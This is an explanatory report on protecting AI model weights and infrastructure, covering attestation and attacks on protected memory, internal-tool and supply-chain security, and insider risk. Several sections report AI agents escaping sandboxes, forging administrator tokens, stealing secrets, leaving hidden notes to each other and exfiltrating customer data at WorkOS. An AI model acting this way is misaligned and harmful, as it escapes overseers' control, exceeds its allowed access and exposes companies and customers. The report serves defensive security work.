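An intruder who takes over a program with permission to decrypt doesn't need to break any encryption. The program requests the data key as usual, the key service authenticates it, and the intruder reads the weights from memory. An intruder can get passwords and other keys in the same way. OpenAI describes how agents used compromised production access at Hugging Face to read Kubernetes Secrets, which other agents later downloaded and decrypted.

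The company can reduce the number of programs that ever hold the readable weights. The serving program needs them, but the website that collects customers' questions does not. RAND points out that most uses of a model don't require flexible access to all the weights, so a company can put the weights behind an interface that resists copying. The interface might accept questions and return answers but have no command for reading the weights. An intruder who controlled the website could then use the model but not download it through the interface.

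An intruder with root access to the serving machine can bypass the interface and read the weights directly from memory. The machine's legitimate administrators can do the same, as can the data centre owner's administrators if the data centre is rented.

### One request in protected memory

Confidential computing is meant to keep data unreadable even to someone with root access. The processor encrypts part of the machine's memory with a key that stays inside the chip, and stops other software from reading that part. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) lists the main versions for servers. Intel's TDX, AMD's SEV-SNP and Arm's CCA each protect a whole virtual machine, a software imitation of a computer that shares its hardware with others. Intel's older SGX protects a smaller region that a program sets aside for its secrets.

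The first version of AMD's memory encryption hid the contents of memory from the hypervisor, the program that runs the virtual machines, but a malicious hypervisor could still rearrange the encrypted memory or put old contents back. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) explains that a later version, SEV-SNP, prevents this with a hardware-enforced table that records who owns each page of memory.

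Before sending a key to a remote machine, the owner of the weights needs to know that the machine has this protection. Remote attestation gives the owner evidence, signed by the hardware, of which software the machine is running. Suppose the owner serves its model from a rented data centre, and a customer asks the model to summarise a contract.

1. The rented machine starts a protected virtual machine that contains the company's serving program. The hardware measures the software by calculating a fingerprint of the virtual machine's initial memory. Changing one character of the program would change the fingerprint.
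2. The chip writes the fingerprint, the settings and its own firmware version into a report. The report also includes a random number that the company's key service has just sent and a public key that belongs to the virtual machine. The chip signs the report with its attestation key.
3. The key service checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates. It compares the fingerprint with those of the programs that the company has approved, checks the firmware version, and uses the random number to rule out an old report.
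4. If everything matches, the HSM decrypts the data key. The key service encrypts the data key again so that only this virtual machine can open it.
5. The virtual machine decrypts the weights into protected memory and loads the model.
6. The customer's contract arrives through an encrypted connection that ends inside the virtual machine. The model writes the summary, which goes back the same way.

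The data centre's administrators can switch the machine off, but if the protection works they see only encrypted memory and traffic. The customer's app can also check a report on the protection before it sends the contract, so the customer doesn't have to take the company's word for it.

Steps 1 to 5 happen when the virtual machine starts, not for every question. Sakurai's measurements imply that verifying a TDX report takes about 14 milliseconds, not counting the time to produce and send it.

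A matching fingerprint identifies the program but doesn't show that it is safe. If the approved serving program has a flaw that lets a customer read its memory, it will still pass attestation. The fingerprint also describes only the memory at startup. If an intruder exploits the program an hour later, the original report doesn't change, and the key service has already released the key.

The protection therefore depends on what the company includes in the measured software. If the system prompt is included, an intruder who edits it changes the fingerprint, and the next virtual machine to start won't receive the data key. Attestation doesn't cover a prompt that the program loads from a database after it starts.

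The protected machine also shares its processor with other software. Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) note that TDX prevents the hypervisor from reading a customer's memory, but both still use the same physical hardware. This sharing can leak secrets indirectly, for instance through how long a calculation takes or how encrypted memory changes. A timeline on the website Unmitigated Risk lists a 2024 attack called HyperTheft that extracted model weights by observing encrypted data in this way.

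### Graphics processors and speed

Large models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), so the protection has to cover those too. Nvidia first shipped a confidential-computing version of its H100 GPU in 2023, according to Unmitigated Risk. In May 2025 Google announced protected machines with H100s for its Kubernetes service. According to Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail*, the current products from Intel, AMD and Nvidia protect entire virtual machines or GPUs.

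Protection slows a job down mainly when data passes between the main processor and the GPU, because one side has to encrypt the data and the other decrypt it. The slowdown therefore depends on how much data the job moves. If encryption doubled the time for each transfer, a request that spends 2 seconds calculating and 0.02 seconds moving data would take about 1 per cent longer, while a job that spends 1 second on each would take 50 per cent longer. A chatbot that keeps its weights on the GPU is closer to the first case. A model too large for the GPU's memory is closer to the second, because it has to fetch parts of its weights repeatedly.

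Phala Network's dstack, a software kit already in use, combines protected processors with protected GPUs and lets developers run ordinary programs inside TDX with few changes. Programs that use it include a tool for hosting notebooks and a front end for a language model. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) ran both programs with no hardware protection, while the checks still reported that Nvidia's protection was on.

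The researchers first took an attestation key from an Intel processor, which let them sign false reports about the main machine. They then presented a genuine report from a GPU in a different computer. A customer would have seen two valid signatures and had no way to tell that the GPU was somewhere else. The check is reliable only if both reports are tied to the same machine, and a forged processor report breaks that link.

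### Physical attacks on protected memory

Chuang and colleagues obtained the Intel key with a small device placed between a server's memory and its motherboard. Another team had built a similar device for an attack called Battering RAM, also published in 2025. That device costs $50, according to The Hacker News (2025), and KU Leuven, where some of the researchers work, says the attacker needs only limited physical access to the motherboard. The table compares the two attacks.

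| | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the equipment | About $50 | Under $1,000 |
| Access needed | The server's motherboard | The server's memory slots, and control of its operating system |
| Type of memory | DDR4 | DDR5, which is newer |
| Protection affected | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP; Nvidia's through forged Intel reports |
| Guarantee lost | Secrecy and integrity of protected memory | Secrecy of protected memory; on Intel, trust in attestation as well |

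*New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a press report that the TEE.fail attack takes three minutes. Chuang and colleagues say earlier research put the cost of equipment for such attacks at around $170,000, but they built theirs from second-hand parts with tweezers and a soldering iron. On RAND's scale, this lowers the budget needed from that of a criminal syndicate (OC3) to that of a hobbyist (OC1), though the attacker would still have to get into the building.

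Both attacks exploit how server processors encrypt memory. If a program writes the same data to the same place twice, the encrypted result is identical, so an observer can recognise repeated values without knowing the key. Intel's earlier version of SGX for personal computers varied the result with every write, so it resisted such attacks. But Chuang and colleagues explain that it could protect only 512 MB of memory. Intel changed the method to raise the limit to 1 TB, and a large model could not have fitted in 512 MB.

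Stealing an attestation key does more damage than stealing one machine's data. Chuang and colleagues took one from a machine that Intel's checks rated as fully up to date, so installing updates would not have helped. An attacker with such a key could run the company's serving program on an unprotected computer and send the key service a report describing a protected one. The signature would be valid and the fingerprint would match, so the key service would release the data key. If the service accepts any genuine Intel processor, the attacker could use a key stolen from a poorly guarded one anywhere in the world.

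An attacker may not need physical access to forge attestation reports. Shen and Qin did so using only software on AMD's EPYC Milan, the first generation of processors with SEV-SNP. Their attacker starts with full control of the host machine, including its firmware, which confidential computing is supposed to withstand. They extracted the secret from which the chip derives its attestation keys, so they could sign reports listing any firmware version. They told AMD about the two parts of the attack in January and April 2026, and AMD acknowledged the first part and issued a security notice about it. Shen and Qin established the result only for Milan, so a cautious key service would refuse to release valuable keys to that generation.

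### The manufacturers' reply

Intel and AMD say that physical attacks are outside their threat model, the set of attacks that a product is meant to resist. In its response to Battering RAM and a related attack called WireTap, Intel says it described the limits of its memory encryption in 2021. It does not plan to issue a CVE, the standard public identifier for a security flaw. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that AMD plans no mitigation against TEE.fail because physical attacks are outside its threat model.

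Intel's fifth-generation Xeon processors and some Xeon 6 models have an integrity mode, which Intel says can provide extra protection against attacks that redirect memory addresses, such as Battering RAM. But TEE.fail reads memory without redirecting anything, and Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it can't change the encryption method of existing processors with an update. As of 2026, Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix.

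The manufacturers have a reasonable case, because they published these limits before the attacks and designed the products for data centres with guards and locked doors. How much the limits matter to a customer depends on who controls physical security at the data centre.

A company that rents machines often wants protection from the provider as well as from other tenants and remote intruders. Other tenants and remote intruders can't touch the hardware, so the company loses no protection against them when physical attacks are excluded. But the provider's technicians can reach the memory slots, and the provider controls the operating system. TEE.fail requires both kinds of access. A government could also order the provider to cooperate. Against these attackers, excluding physical attacks removes much of the protection the customer was paying for.

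Chuang and colleagues see the same gap in services that already depend on protected memory. BuilderNet, which handles millions of dollars a month, helps to assemble blocks of transactions for the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. It uses TDX so that its users needn't trust the people who run its machines. The researchers showed that a dishonest operator could extract its secrets and trade ahead of users without detection. Confidential computing therefore protects customers who rent machines well against the provider's software and remote staff, but they still have to trust the provider's control of the building where the machines are kept.

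A developer that guards its own data centre can accept the manufacturers' position more easily, since it decides who gets near the machines. Protected memory is still useful there, because it can stop an intruder who gains root access over the network or an administrator working remotely. But the developer still needs guards, because many employees who could never have spent $170,000 could afford a device that costs under $1,000. A developer that wants SL4 protection for its weights therefore needs to use confidential computing, control who can open a server, and inspect new servers before installing them in case someone added a device in transit.

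### Checking where a machine is

Ordinary attestation shows that a processor is genuine but not whether it is in a guarded building. The physical attacks have made its location important. One answer is for the key service to keep a list of trusted processors, each of which has a unique identifier. The organisation that guards a machine signs a certificate for its processor's identifier, and the key service releases the data key only if the identifier in the attestation report matches a certificate. A report forged with a stolen attestation key still carries the identifier of the processor the key came from, so it fails unless that processor is on the list.

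Sakurai compares three schemes that work in roughly this way.

| Scheme | Who can vouch for a machine | Processors covered |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK | Cloud providers registered with AMD | AMD SEV-SNP |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | Any owner | Intel SGX and TDX |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation | Intel, AMD and Arm |

AMD's scheme gives a cloud provider its own signing key instead of a list of chips. A prototype of Sakurai's own proposal, TEE Anchor, added about 5 milliseconds to each check on Intel machines. Sakurai tested the Arm version on emulated hardware because no production machines were available. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain services are introducing similar measures, either location checks or lists of approved processors, in response to their findings.

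A certificate shows who manages a machine, but the company still has to judge how well that operator guards it. Sakurai leaves out attackers with physical access to the organisation's own machines, such as a bribed technician. Chip lists also don't help against the attack on Milan processors, because an intruder can carry it out remotely on a listed machine. AMD's scheme may be no better on those processors, because its keys depend on the security of the chip's own key, as Shen and Qin explain.

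Someone also has to keep the list up to date. If the company sells an old server and forgets to cancel its certificate, the buyer can attack the server's memory at leisure and the server will still pass the check. Sakurai's design lets the organisation cancel a certificate itself, which is faster than reporting the machine to the manufacturer and waiting for it to act.

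## Securing the operators' own software tools

The key service described above releases a model's data key only to programs on an approved list. Staff use the operator's own software tools to build, approve and install those programs. If an intruder altered the serving program in the build system before anyone calculated its fingerprint, the company would put the altered program's fingerprint on the list. Attestation would then succeed, and the key service would release the data key to the altered program.

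### Why intruders choose internal tools

An intruder who takes over one internal tool can gain access to many systems, because those systems install the software the tool supplies or run the commands it sends.

| Tool | What staff use it for | What an intruder gains |
|---|---|---|
| Package server | Storing copies of outside software for other machines to install | A way to put altered software on all those machines |
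| Build system | Turning source code into finished programs | A way to change a program after engineers have reviewed its code |
| Secret store | Keeping passwords and keys for programs | Many credentials at once |
| Deployment console | Installing and configuring programs on servers | Control of every server it manages |
| Dashboard | Looking up measurements or customer records | The records, and often a credential for the database behind them |

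Composio, a company that connects AI agents to other software, stores its customers' credentials so that the agents can sign in. Kapoor's *The Composio breach* describes how an intruder started with access to one employee's Gmail account and obtained about 5,241 keys and 5,001 GitHub tokens. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reports that attackers took over GoodCloud, the remote management service for GL.iNet routers, and used it to install malicious software on the routers. The attackers did not have to break into each customer's systems separately.

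Storm-0940, one of the groups that use ARTEX, tried both approaches in October. The group's password guesses all failed, according to *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack* in Tom's Hardware. The group also held stolen credentials for ConnectWise cloud applications, which customers had allowed to access their Microsoft accounts. The security company Huntress saw sign-in activity from the attackers' address at almost 1,000 organisations, and more than 300 of the sign-ins succeeded.

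Companies often guard internal tools less carefully than their products, because customers never see the tools and staff may assume that the company network keeps strangers out. In July 2026, researchers from Hacktron broke into the server that hosted OpenAI's community forum and found users' sign-in tokens, including some that belonged to OpenAI employees. Mint's *Hackers used Anthropic’s Claude to break into OpenAI* reports that the tokens also worked on ChatGPT, and that the researchers used an employee's account to read OpenAI's private code and suggest a change to it. The tokens gave more access than a forum needs to identify who is posting, and OpenAI has since narrowed what its tokens permit. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* describes a similar weakness at Anthropic, where the startup Cathedral got into some internal systems through third-party business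 software.

### WorkOS's sales application

WorkOS sells login and user-management software to other companies. In October 2026 an AI agent took customer data from an application that WorkOS's sales staff used to look up accounts. The agent belonged to a security researcher who was running tests with ARTEX, and it had escaped from the test environment.

WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) lists four weaknesses. The application's programming interface was open to the internet. It accepted a predictable credential that WorkOS had meant only for developers' own machines. It set no limit on how many requests a caller could make. The company's monitoring did not detect the agent's activity. The agent first got in on 25 October and copied records in bulk on 30 October.

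Fixing either of the first two weaknesses would probably have kept the agent out, since it had to both reach the interface and sign in. A limit on requests would have helped less. Even if limited to 100 records a minute, an agent could copy 720,000 in five days, so a limit is useful mainly if someone notices the intruder in the meantime.

WorkOS had moved most of its internal tools to a newer platform with stronger standard controls, but this application was still on the old one. OpenCode lost its customers' keys in the same month through an old system it was shutting down. A company in the middle of such a move should first take the tools still on the old system off the internet, even if it can't migrate them for months.

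The application held names, contact details, account histories and excerpts from sales calls and support conversations. WorkOS's *October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) says there is no evidence that the intrusion reached the services WorkOS runs for customers. An outside forensics firm confirmed whose agent was responsible. The researcher says they deleted the data and did not share it. WorkOS later blocked internet access to all the tools it had built for its own use, according to Help Net Security.

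### The package server at OpenAI

OpenAI ran Artifactory, a package server made by JFrog, in the environment where it trains and tests models. Agents there needed software packages for their tasks, and the server was supposed to fetch them so that the agents' sandboxes (the isolated environments they run in) would not contact public package sites directly. In the summer of 2026, agents gained administrator rights on the server three times and used it to reach the internet, which led to the break-in at Hugging Face.

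OpenAI intentionally let many of the training and test runs use the same credential for the server, which made it harder to tell which run had sent a request. OpenAI says the credential also let agents in separate runs leave notes for one another without exploiting any flaw. On 26 June, agents used it together with a previously unknown software flaw to gain administrator access. Giving each run its own credential, valid only until the run ended, might not have prevented this. But it would have made the run easier to identify, and OpenAI could have cancelled its credential without disrupting other runs.

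The server's network access was another weakness. The server could contact the internet to download packages, while the sandboxes could not. Agents found ways to make it fetch other things, so it became a confused deputy that used its own network access for programs that had none. A firewall that allowed only a few approved package sites would have blocked most of these requests, but not all, since attackers can also upload files to public package sites.

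The agents used administrator access to install extensions that ran commands on the server. OpenAI took the server offline on 5 July and had a rebuilt server running early the next day. The company removed the shared credential from new runs, blocked the functions containing the known flaws, and restricted the kinds of request that agents could make.

The security tests resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet through the rebuilt server just after midnight on 8 July. OpenAI had blocked the known flaws, but the server still had wider network access than the programs it served, so agents could reach the internet by finding another flaw. The server also answered some callers that had not logged in. On 9 July it gave anonymous callers tokens valid for a year, but their attempts to become administrators failed.

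On 13 July, agents ran code on the rebuilt server, copied its signing key and forged an administrator token. The server's software could read the key directly, which a hardware security module (HSM) would have prevented.

OpenAI discovered this theft only after 19 July, so the server still trusted the stolen key that day. Agents in another test, running a different model, used the leftover copy of the key to become administrators again. Deleting the accounts that earlier agents had created would not have stopped them, because anyone with the key could create more.

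Later the same day, agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud secret store, including master keys for the package server and credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. They also set up load balancers, which pass outside traffic to internal machines and could have exposed part of the research infrastructure to the internet. OpenAI says none of this affected customer data or its products.

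### OpenAI's redesign

As an immediate response, OpenAI cut off the sandboxes' outbound connections and their access to the package server on 20 July, and later removed the server from that environment. Its August report describes a longer-term design, parts of which the company was still introducing.

Research clusters may connect only to approved destinations. Runs that OpenAI considers high-risk may not reach the internet even indirectly through another service, as agents had done through the package server. For specific tasks, these runs may use a service that supplies saved copies of web content. Other runs may use that service to fetch live pages, but only when OpenAI allows it case by case. The design also aims to prevent programs from changing their own network limits, as agents did when they set up the load balancers.

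Code from high-risk or untrusted models must run inside a virtual machine. Ordinary containers share one operating system kernel, so a flaw in the kernel can let an intruder out of a container and into everything else on the machine. On 19 July agents escaped from a container through a Linux flaw that was already public. Installing the update might have stopped them. A virtual machine has its own operating system, so an intruder who takes it over still needs another flaw to reach the host.

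Two independent layers of network controls now restrict each high-risk run, one at the sandbox and one at the surrounding cluster. If each layer fails against 1 attack in 100 and the failures are independent, both fail against only 1 attack in 10,000. But if one administrator account can change both layers, an intruder who steals that account can switch them both off.

OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that sandboxes can still contact. Removing a service gives the strongest protection, because agents can then no longer misuse it. A service that has to stay should have no more network access than the programs that use it.

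These measures directly address the July failures, but the available description of the measures comes from OpenAI. The list of approved destinations will need regular review because researchers will keep finding reasons to add to it.

### The TanStack attack

Even a well-guarded package server will distribute malicious software if its owner downloads some. In a software supply chain attack, an attacker adds malicious code to a package that many organisations use, and those organisations then install the code themselves as part of a routine update.

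On 11 May 2026 an attacker published malicious versions of packages from TanStack, a widely used collection of free libraries for web applications. These versions stole credentials from machines that installed them. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that 84 of them appeared within six minutes. *Mini Shai-Hulud May 11 Wave (CVE-2026-45321)* (NewMaxx, 2026) reports that the attack spread to at least 169 packages, including some from the French AI company Mistral, though security companies tracking the attack reported different counts.

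OpenAI was among the victims. *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the malicious software affected two employees' devices and took a limited number of credentials from code repositories those employees could open. The repositories also contained the certificates OpenAI uses to sign its apps, which let a customer's device tell a real ChatGPT app from a fake. OpenAI found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates or altered its software, but it replaced the certificates anyway.

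When OpenAI replaced its certificates, cancelling the old one at once might have caused macOS to refuse to open newly downloaded copies of genuine apps, so OpenAI gave Mac users until 12 June to update. In the meantime, it blocked new notarisation, a check that Apple requires for Mac apps, under the old certificate. A fake app signed with that certificate would then fail to open unless the user overrode the warning.

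OpenAI had been rolling out a setting that makes package managers reject very new releases, but the two affected devices didn't have it yet. OpenAI says the setting would have prevented the infection. WorkOS had also chosen a suitable control but was attacked before the control covered every machine.

Grafana Labs, the monitoring company, was another victim. Its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) says the intruder reached the company's GitHub environment but not its customers' production systems. Keeping source code separate from running services may have limited the harm in such cases, although a stolen repository can still contain credentials for those services.

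### How to secure internal tools

A company can check for each of the measures below by looking for a specific sign that it is missing.

| Measure | How its absence shows | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| List the tools | Nobody can name the owner of a dashboard that is still running | Staff time, and the loss of some convenient tools |
| Remove internet exposure | The tool answers a computer outside the company network | Staff must connect through a VPN |
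| Use individual identities | One account name appears in the logs for many people or programs | More accounts to create and cancel |
| Separate build from release | A build job can publish a program without approval | Slower releases, including urgent repairs |
| Sign and verify software | A test server runs a program that someone has altered by hand | Keys to protect, and outages when a signature expires |
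| Pin dependencies | Building the same source code on two days gives different contents | Someone must review and install updates |
| Rebuild after a compromise | An old token or key still works after the clean-up | Hours or days without the tool |

The list should include tools that suppliers run and tools that staff have connected to their work accounts, because a list of only the company's own servers would miss both. Cypress, which makes software-testing tools, had to notify organisations after an incident at Metabase, an outside service it used for internal analytics. According to Cypress (2026), its own cloud product kept running normally. Morey Haber of the security company BeyondTrust told Security Magazine that an intruder got into internal systems at the web-hosting company Vercel through an outside AI tool with access to a Google work account.

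A VPN or company login page keeps most strangers away from a tool, but the tool should still check each user's identity. Otherwise any intruder who gets into the network can use it, as happened with the tool server at Chainstack. Credentials that developers use on their laptops should not work on live systems.

### From source code to a signed release

A build machine has to run code from many sources, including outside libraries. The company should assume that some of that code may be hostile and keep the credentials for publishing finished software on a different machine.

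1. A second engineer reviews the change to the source code.
2. A newly created build machine, with no publishing credentials, turns the reviewed code into a finished program.
3. Another machine builds the same code separately. A release service compares the two results and stops if their fingerprints differ.
4. An engineer approves the release. The release service asks an HSM to sign the program's fingerprint, together with a record of the source code and the build machine.
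5. Before a server runs the new program, it calculates the fingerprint again and verifies the signature. If either check fails, it keeps the old version.

If someone alters the finished file on its way to the servers, the file fails the check in step 5. If an intruder alters the program on one build machine, it fails at step 3, as long as the other machine is clean. But if both machines install the same compromised library, they produce the same malicious program, and the release service will sign it.

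The attack on TanStack shows why signatures alone are not enough. GitLab says the attacker exploited weaknesses in the automated build process to publish the malicious packages "under a trusted identity". The attacker took a temporary token from a running build machine, so they did not need a stored password. NewMaxx adds that the malicious versions carried attestations, which are signed statements about how they were built. Those statements could be correct that the packages came from TanStack's build process, even though an attacker had got into it.

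TanStack's release controls had other weaknesses. devtake's *TanStack npm supply chain postmortem* reports that seven maintainers could publish packages, and a thief needed only one maintainer's credentials to do so. GitHub, which owns npm, responded with plans for a review period before packages become public. That would give maintainers time to notice a release they didn't make.

Tampering on OpenAI's package server is another reason to verify software before running it. Starting on 9 July, agents got the server to store an altered program image (a packaged copy of a program and its files) under the name of a trusted one. Any machine that requested the image by name could have received the altered copy, though OpenAI found no evidence that another run had used it. A machine that compared the image's fingerprint with an approved one would have rejected the altered copy, even though it came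 from the company's own server.

### Pinning outside software

Most programs depend on outside packages, which often depend on further packages. Pinning means recording the exact version and fingerprint of each package, so that a build uses only those files. A new version then enters the program only when someone changes the record.

Pinning protects a company only if the recorded version is safe. A developer who updated the record during the TanStack attack would have pinned the malicious version. Waiting before installing new releases reduces this risk. The malicious TanStack packages were available for hours, and ITWeb's *October's cyber scares are the new reality* reports that a malicious release of LiteLLM, the gateway software mentioned earlier, was available for about two hours on 21 October. A company that waited seven days before installing new releases would have avoided both attacks.

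Malicious releases could still be discovered if every company waited to install new releases. Security companies can examine new packages in isolated environments without installing them on working machines, and TanStack learned of its compromise from an outsider.

Waiting also delays security fixes, which is a more serious problem. ITWeb reports that the developers of PHP, a programming language used by many websites, released fixes for two critical flaws on 21 October. CISA added both to its catalogue of exploited flaws on 26 October, two days before a website with a seven-day wait would have installed the fixes. A company should therefore be able to shorten the wait for an urgent fix after someone has examined it.

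### Rebuilding after a compromise

An intruder with administrator rights on a tool can change its software, create accounts and leave files for later use. Removing only the changes that investigators find may leave others behind. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts created by agents and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages. The company also began fully rebuilding the compromised cluster, its database and its storage.

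It is safer to rebuild on new machines, using software from a source the intruder could not alter. The company should replace every credential the old tool held, including its signing keys, and make other systems reject the old ones. It should also delete and recreate cached packages. hari7261's *TanStack npm Supply-Chain Attack (May 2026)* (2026), an unofficial checklist, recommends clearing these caches because a clean build machine could otherwise reuse a malicious file.

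Investigators may need the old storage as evidence, so they should keep a copy offline. The rebuilt tool should receive only the data it needs, such as the list of approved packages. The company should also change the design that let the intruder in. OpenAI's first rebuild left the package server with wide network access, and agents were using that access again within two days.

### What the restrictions cost researchers

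Researchers lose some freedom when a company adopts these measures. Suppose 100 researchers each need one new package a week, and a security engineer spends 15 minutes checking each request. The checks take 25 hours a week, and a researcher may wait a day for a package that used to install in seconds. If the company has already approved 90 of the 100 packages, the engineer's work falls to two and a half hours, but the ten researchers with unusual requests still wait.

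OpenAI had accepted wider access because some research needed packages or web pages. Its new design applies the strictest rules only to high-risk work, which should reduce delays for other researchers. This depends on the company classifying each project correctly, and a model that staff consider harmless may be more capable than they expect.

Cutting off access can also make some of an agent's tasks impossible. In May an agent at OpenAI had to complete a spreadsheet using files that it could not download, so it tried to break into the package server. Later, 93 per cent of the test tasks that agents discussed in messages on the server were among the 22 per cent that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Researchers who remove a tool or a connection therefore have a reason to check that agents can still complete the tasks that depended on it, although the figures don't show that impossible tasks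 alone caused the break-ins.

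## Limiting what people inside the organisation can take or change

Even a company that secures its internal tools well has to let some people use them. An engineer who approves releases can approve a bad one, and a researcher who works on a model's weights may be able to copy them.

US government definitions of insider risk require that a person has authorised access and that their actions cause harm. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) points out that the harm needn't be deliberate, so the term covers an employee who emails a confidential file to the wrong address as well as a spy.

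### Kinds of insider

| Insider | Example | What helps most |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious employee | An engineer copies designs for a rival company | Approval by a second person; limits on how much anyone can copy |
| Coerced employee | A blackmailer orders an administrator to hand over a key | Approval by a second person; a confidential way to ask for help |
| Careless employee | A developer saves a password in public code | Narrow permissions, so that a mistake exposes less |
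| Contractor | A supplier's worker shares a login with friends | An account for each worker, limited to the contracted task |
| Outsider using an employee's account | A criminal signs in with a stolen password | Physical security keys; permissions that expire |

Contractors need separate attention because another company hires them, vets them and often manages their laptops. Two of the best-known American leak cases that Pistillo and colleagues list, those of Edward Snowden and Harold Martin, involved contractors.

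When a researcher's account starts copying files at three in the morning, the company may not be able to tell whether the researcher is stealing them, someone is blackmailing the researcher, or a criminal has the password. The most useful controls therefore work in all three cases.

### Why access control lets insiders in

Access control checks whether a request is permitted, not the reason for it. Suppose a support engineer who is allowed to look up customers' records looks up a neighbour out of curiosity. Authentication and authorisation both succeed, because the engineer is who they claim to be and their job includes such searches.

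Least privilege reduces the damage insiders can do by removing access they don't need. But the people who work on the weights every day need access to them, and could do the most harm with them. The company can limit how they use that access by requiring someone else's approval, setting a time limit, specifying which software they must use and capping how much data can leave.

### The documents Linwei Ding took from Google

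Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* reports that he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages covered Google's AI chips, its network cards and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the material to his own computer. By then he was running an AI company he had founded in China.

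Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that he took more than 500 files, while Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026) reports about 14,000 pages, of which 105 contained trade secrets.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that the judge threw out the espionage counts in August because there was too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that he would benefit the Chinese government. The trade-secret counts stood. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, the judge sentenced him on 1 September to 12 months minus one day in prison, two years of supervised release, more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine. He is appealing, and the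 US State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

The sentence came more than four years after the first upload, and each count carried a maximum of ten years. Someone who hopes to build a business on stolen designs may think that risk is worth taking, so a company can't rely on the courts to deter theft.

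Ding's lawyers argued that many Google employees and contractors could open much of the same material. US law protects a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, so the argument could have mattered, but the jury rejected it. Even so, a company that lets thousands of people read a chip design is barely applying least privilege.

A filter on outgoing files might not have stopped Ding either. He uploaded the files to Google's own cloud service, which a Google engineer has good reason to use at work, so a rule that blocked unfamiliar storage sites would have let the uploads through. To stop them, the filter would have had to check whether the receiving account belonged to the company or to a private person.

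Prosecutors also said that an intern used Ding's identity badge several times while Ding was in China, to make it look as though he was in the office. Like a server that accepts a stolen token, a door reader that checks only a badge does not verify who is using it.

### The contractor and Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 40 companies access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. It wanted them to fix their own flaws before attackers had a similar model. A handful of people in a private online chat reportedly gained access to it on the day of the announcement. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays Bloomberg's report that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group used that person's access and guessed where the model was, helped by details of Anthropic's past practices that hackers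 had taken from the AI training company Mercor.

Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through "one of our third-party vendor environments", according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model*. CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model* adds that the company had so far detected no breach outside that environment. Bloomberg reported the details about the contractor and the guess, citing a person familiar with the matter, and Anthropic's statements don't confirm them.

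Nobody reported that the group had taken the weights. It had access to a restricted model and, according to Bloomberg, had not used it for cyberattacks. Encrypting the weights or limiting outgoing data would not have prevented this access, because the group only had to send questions and receive answers.

If Bloomberg's reporting is right, the server should have checked whether this contractor's account had permission to use this model, rather than letting in anyone who guessed the location. In a 2025 security report, Anthropic listed controls that outside partners must have, including protection against insiders and approval of access to models. A company that relies on such requirements needs to test whether its partners meet them.

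David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, told Fortune that a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had access. His estimate supports limiting the number of users as well as the number of companies. The online group that got in apparently had a contractor's help, so its success doesn't show that China had already got in too, as Lindner claimed it did.

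### Approval by a second person

Two-person authorisation requires a second person to approve a sensitive action. In 2025 Anthropic applied it to accessing model weights. An employee had to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's authorisation at the time of the request. The permission then expired automatically.

The rule that nobody can open the weights alone makes theft harder for most kinds of insider. A malicious employee must recruit or deceive a colleague, and a criminal with one stolen account needs a second. A blackmailer gains less by threatening one employee, who can truthfully say that they can't open the weights alone. If an employee is careless, a colleague may notice the mistake.

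If 1 employee in 1,000 were willing to steal the weights, two employees picked at random would both be willing about once in a million pairs. This estimate applies to two-person approval only if the system chooses the approver, preferably from another team, and the requester can't ask for a friend, since a thief would look for a willing accomplice.

The approver also has to see what the permission allows. "Access for debugging" could mean reading one error message or copying the whole model. As with an agent's requests, the approval prompt should state the specific action, such as "Copy 1 TB of weights to machine 7". The approver should use a separate security key on a separate computer, since an intruder on a shared computer might be able to both make and approve a request. No single administrator should be able to add approvers or switch off the approval requirement.

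If the serving cluster fails at night and the only approver is asleep, customers may lose the service for hours. The company can keep a rota of approvers, or allow one engineer to act alone under an emergency procedure that immediately alerts several others. An insider could fake an emergency, so somebody should review every use of that procedure the next day.

### Permissions that expire

Suppose 20 engineers have permanent access to the weights. A year has 8,760 hours, so the company is exposed for 175,200 account-hours a year. If each engineer needs access for only two hours a month, temporary permissions cut the total to 480, a reduction of more than 99 per cent.

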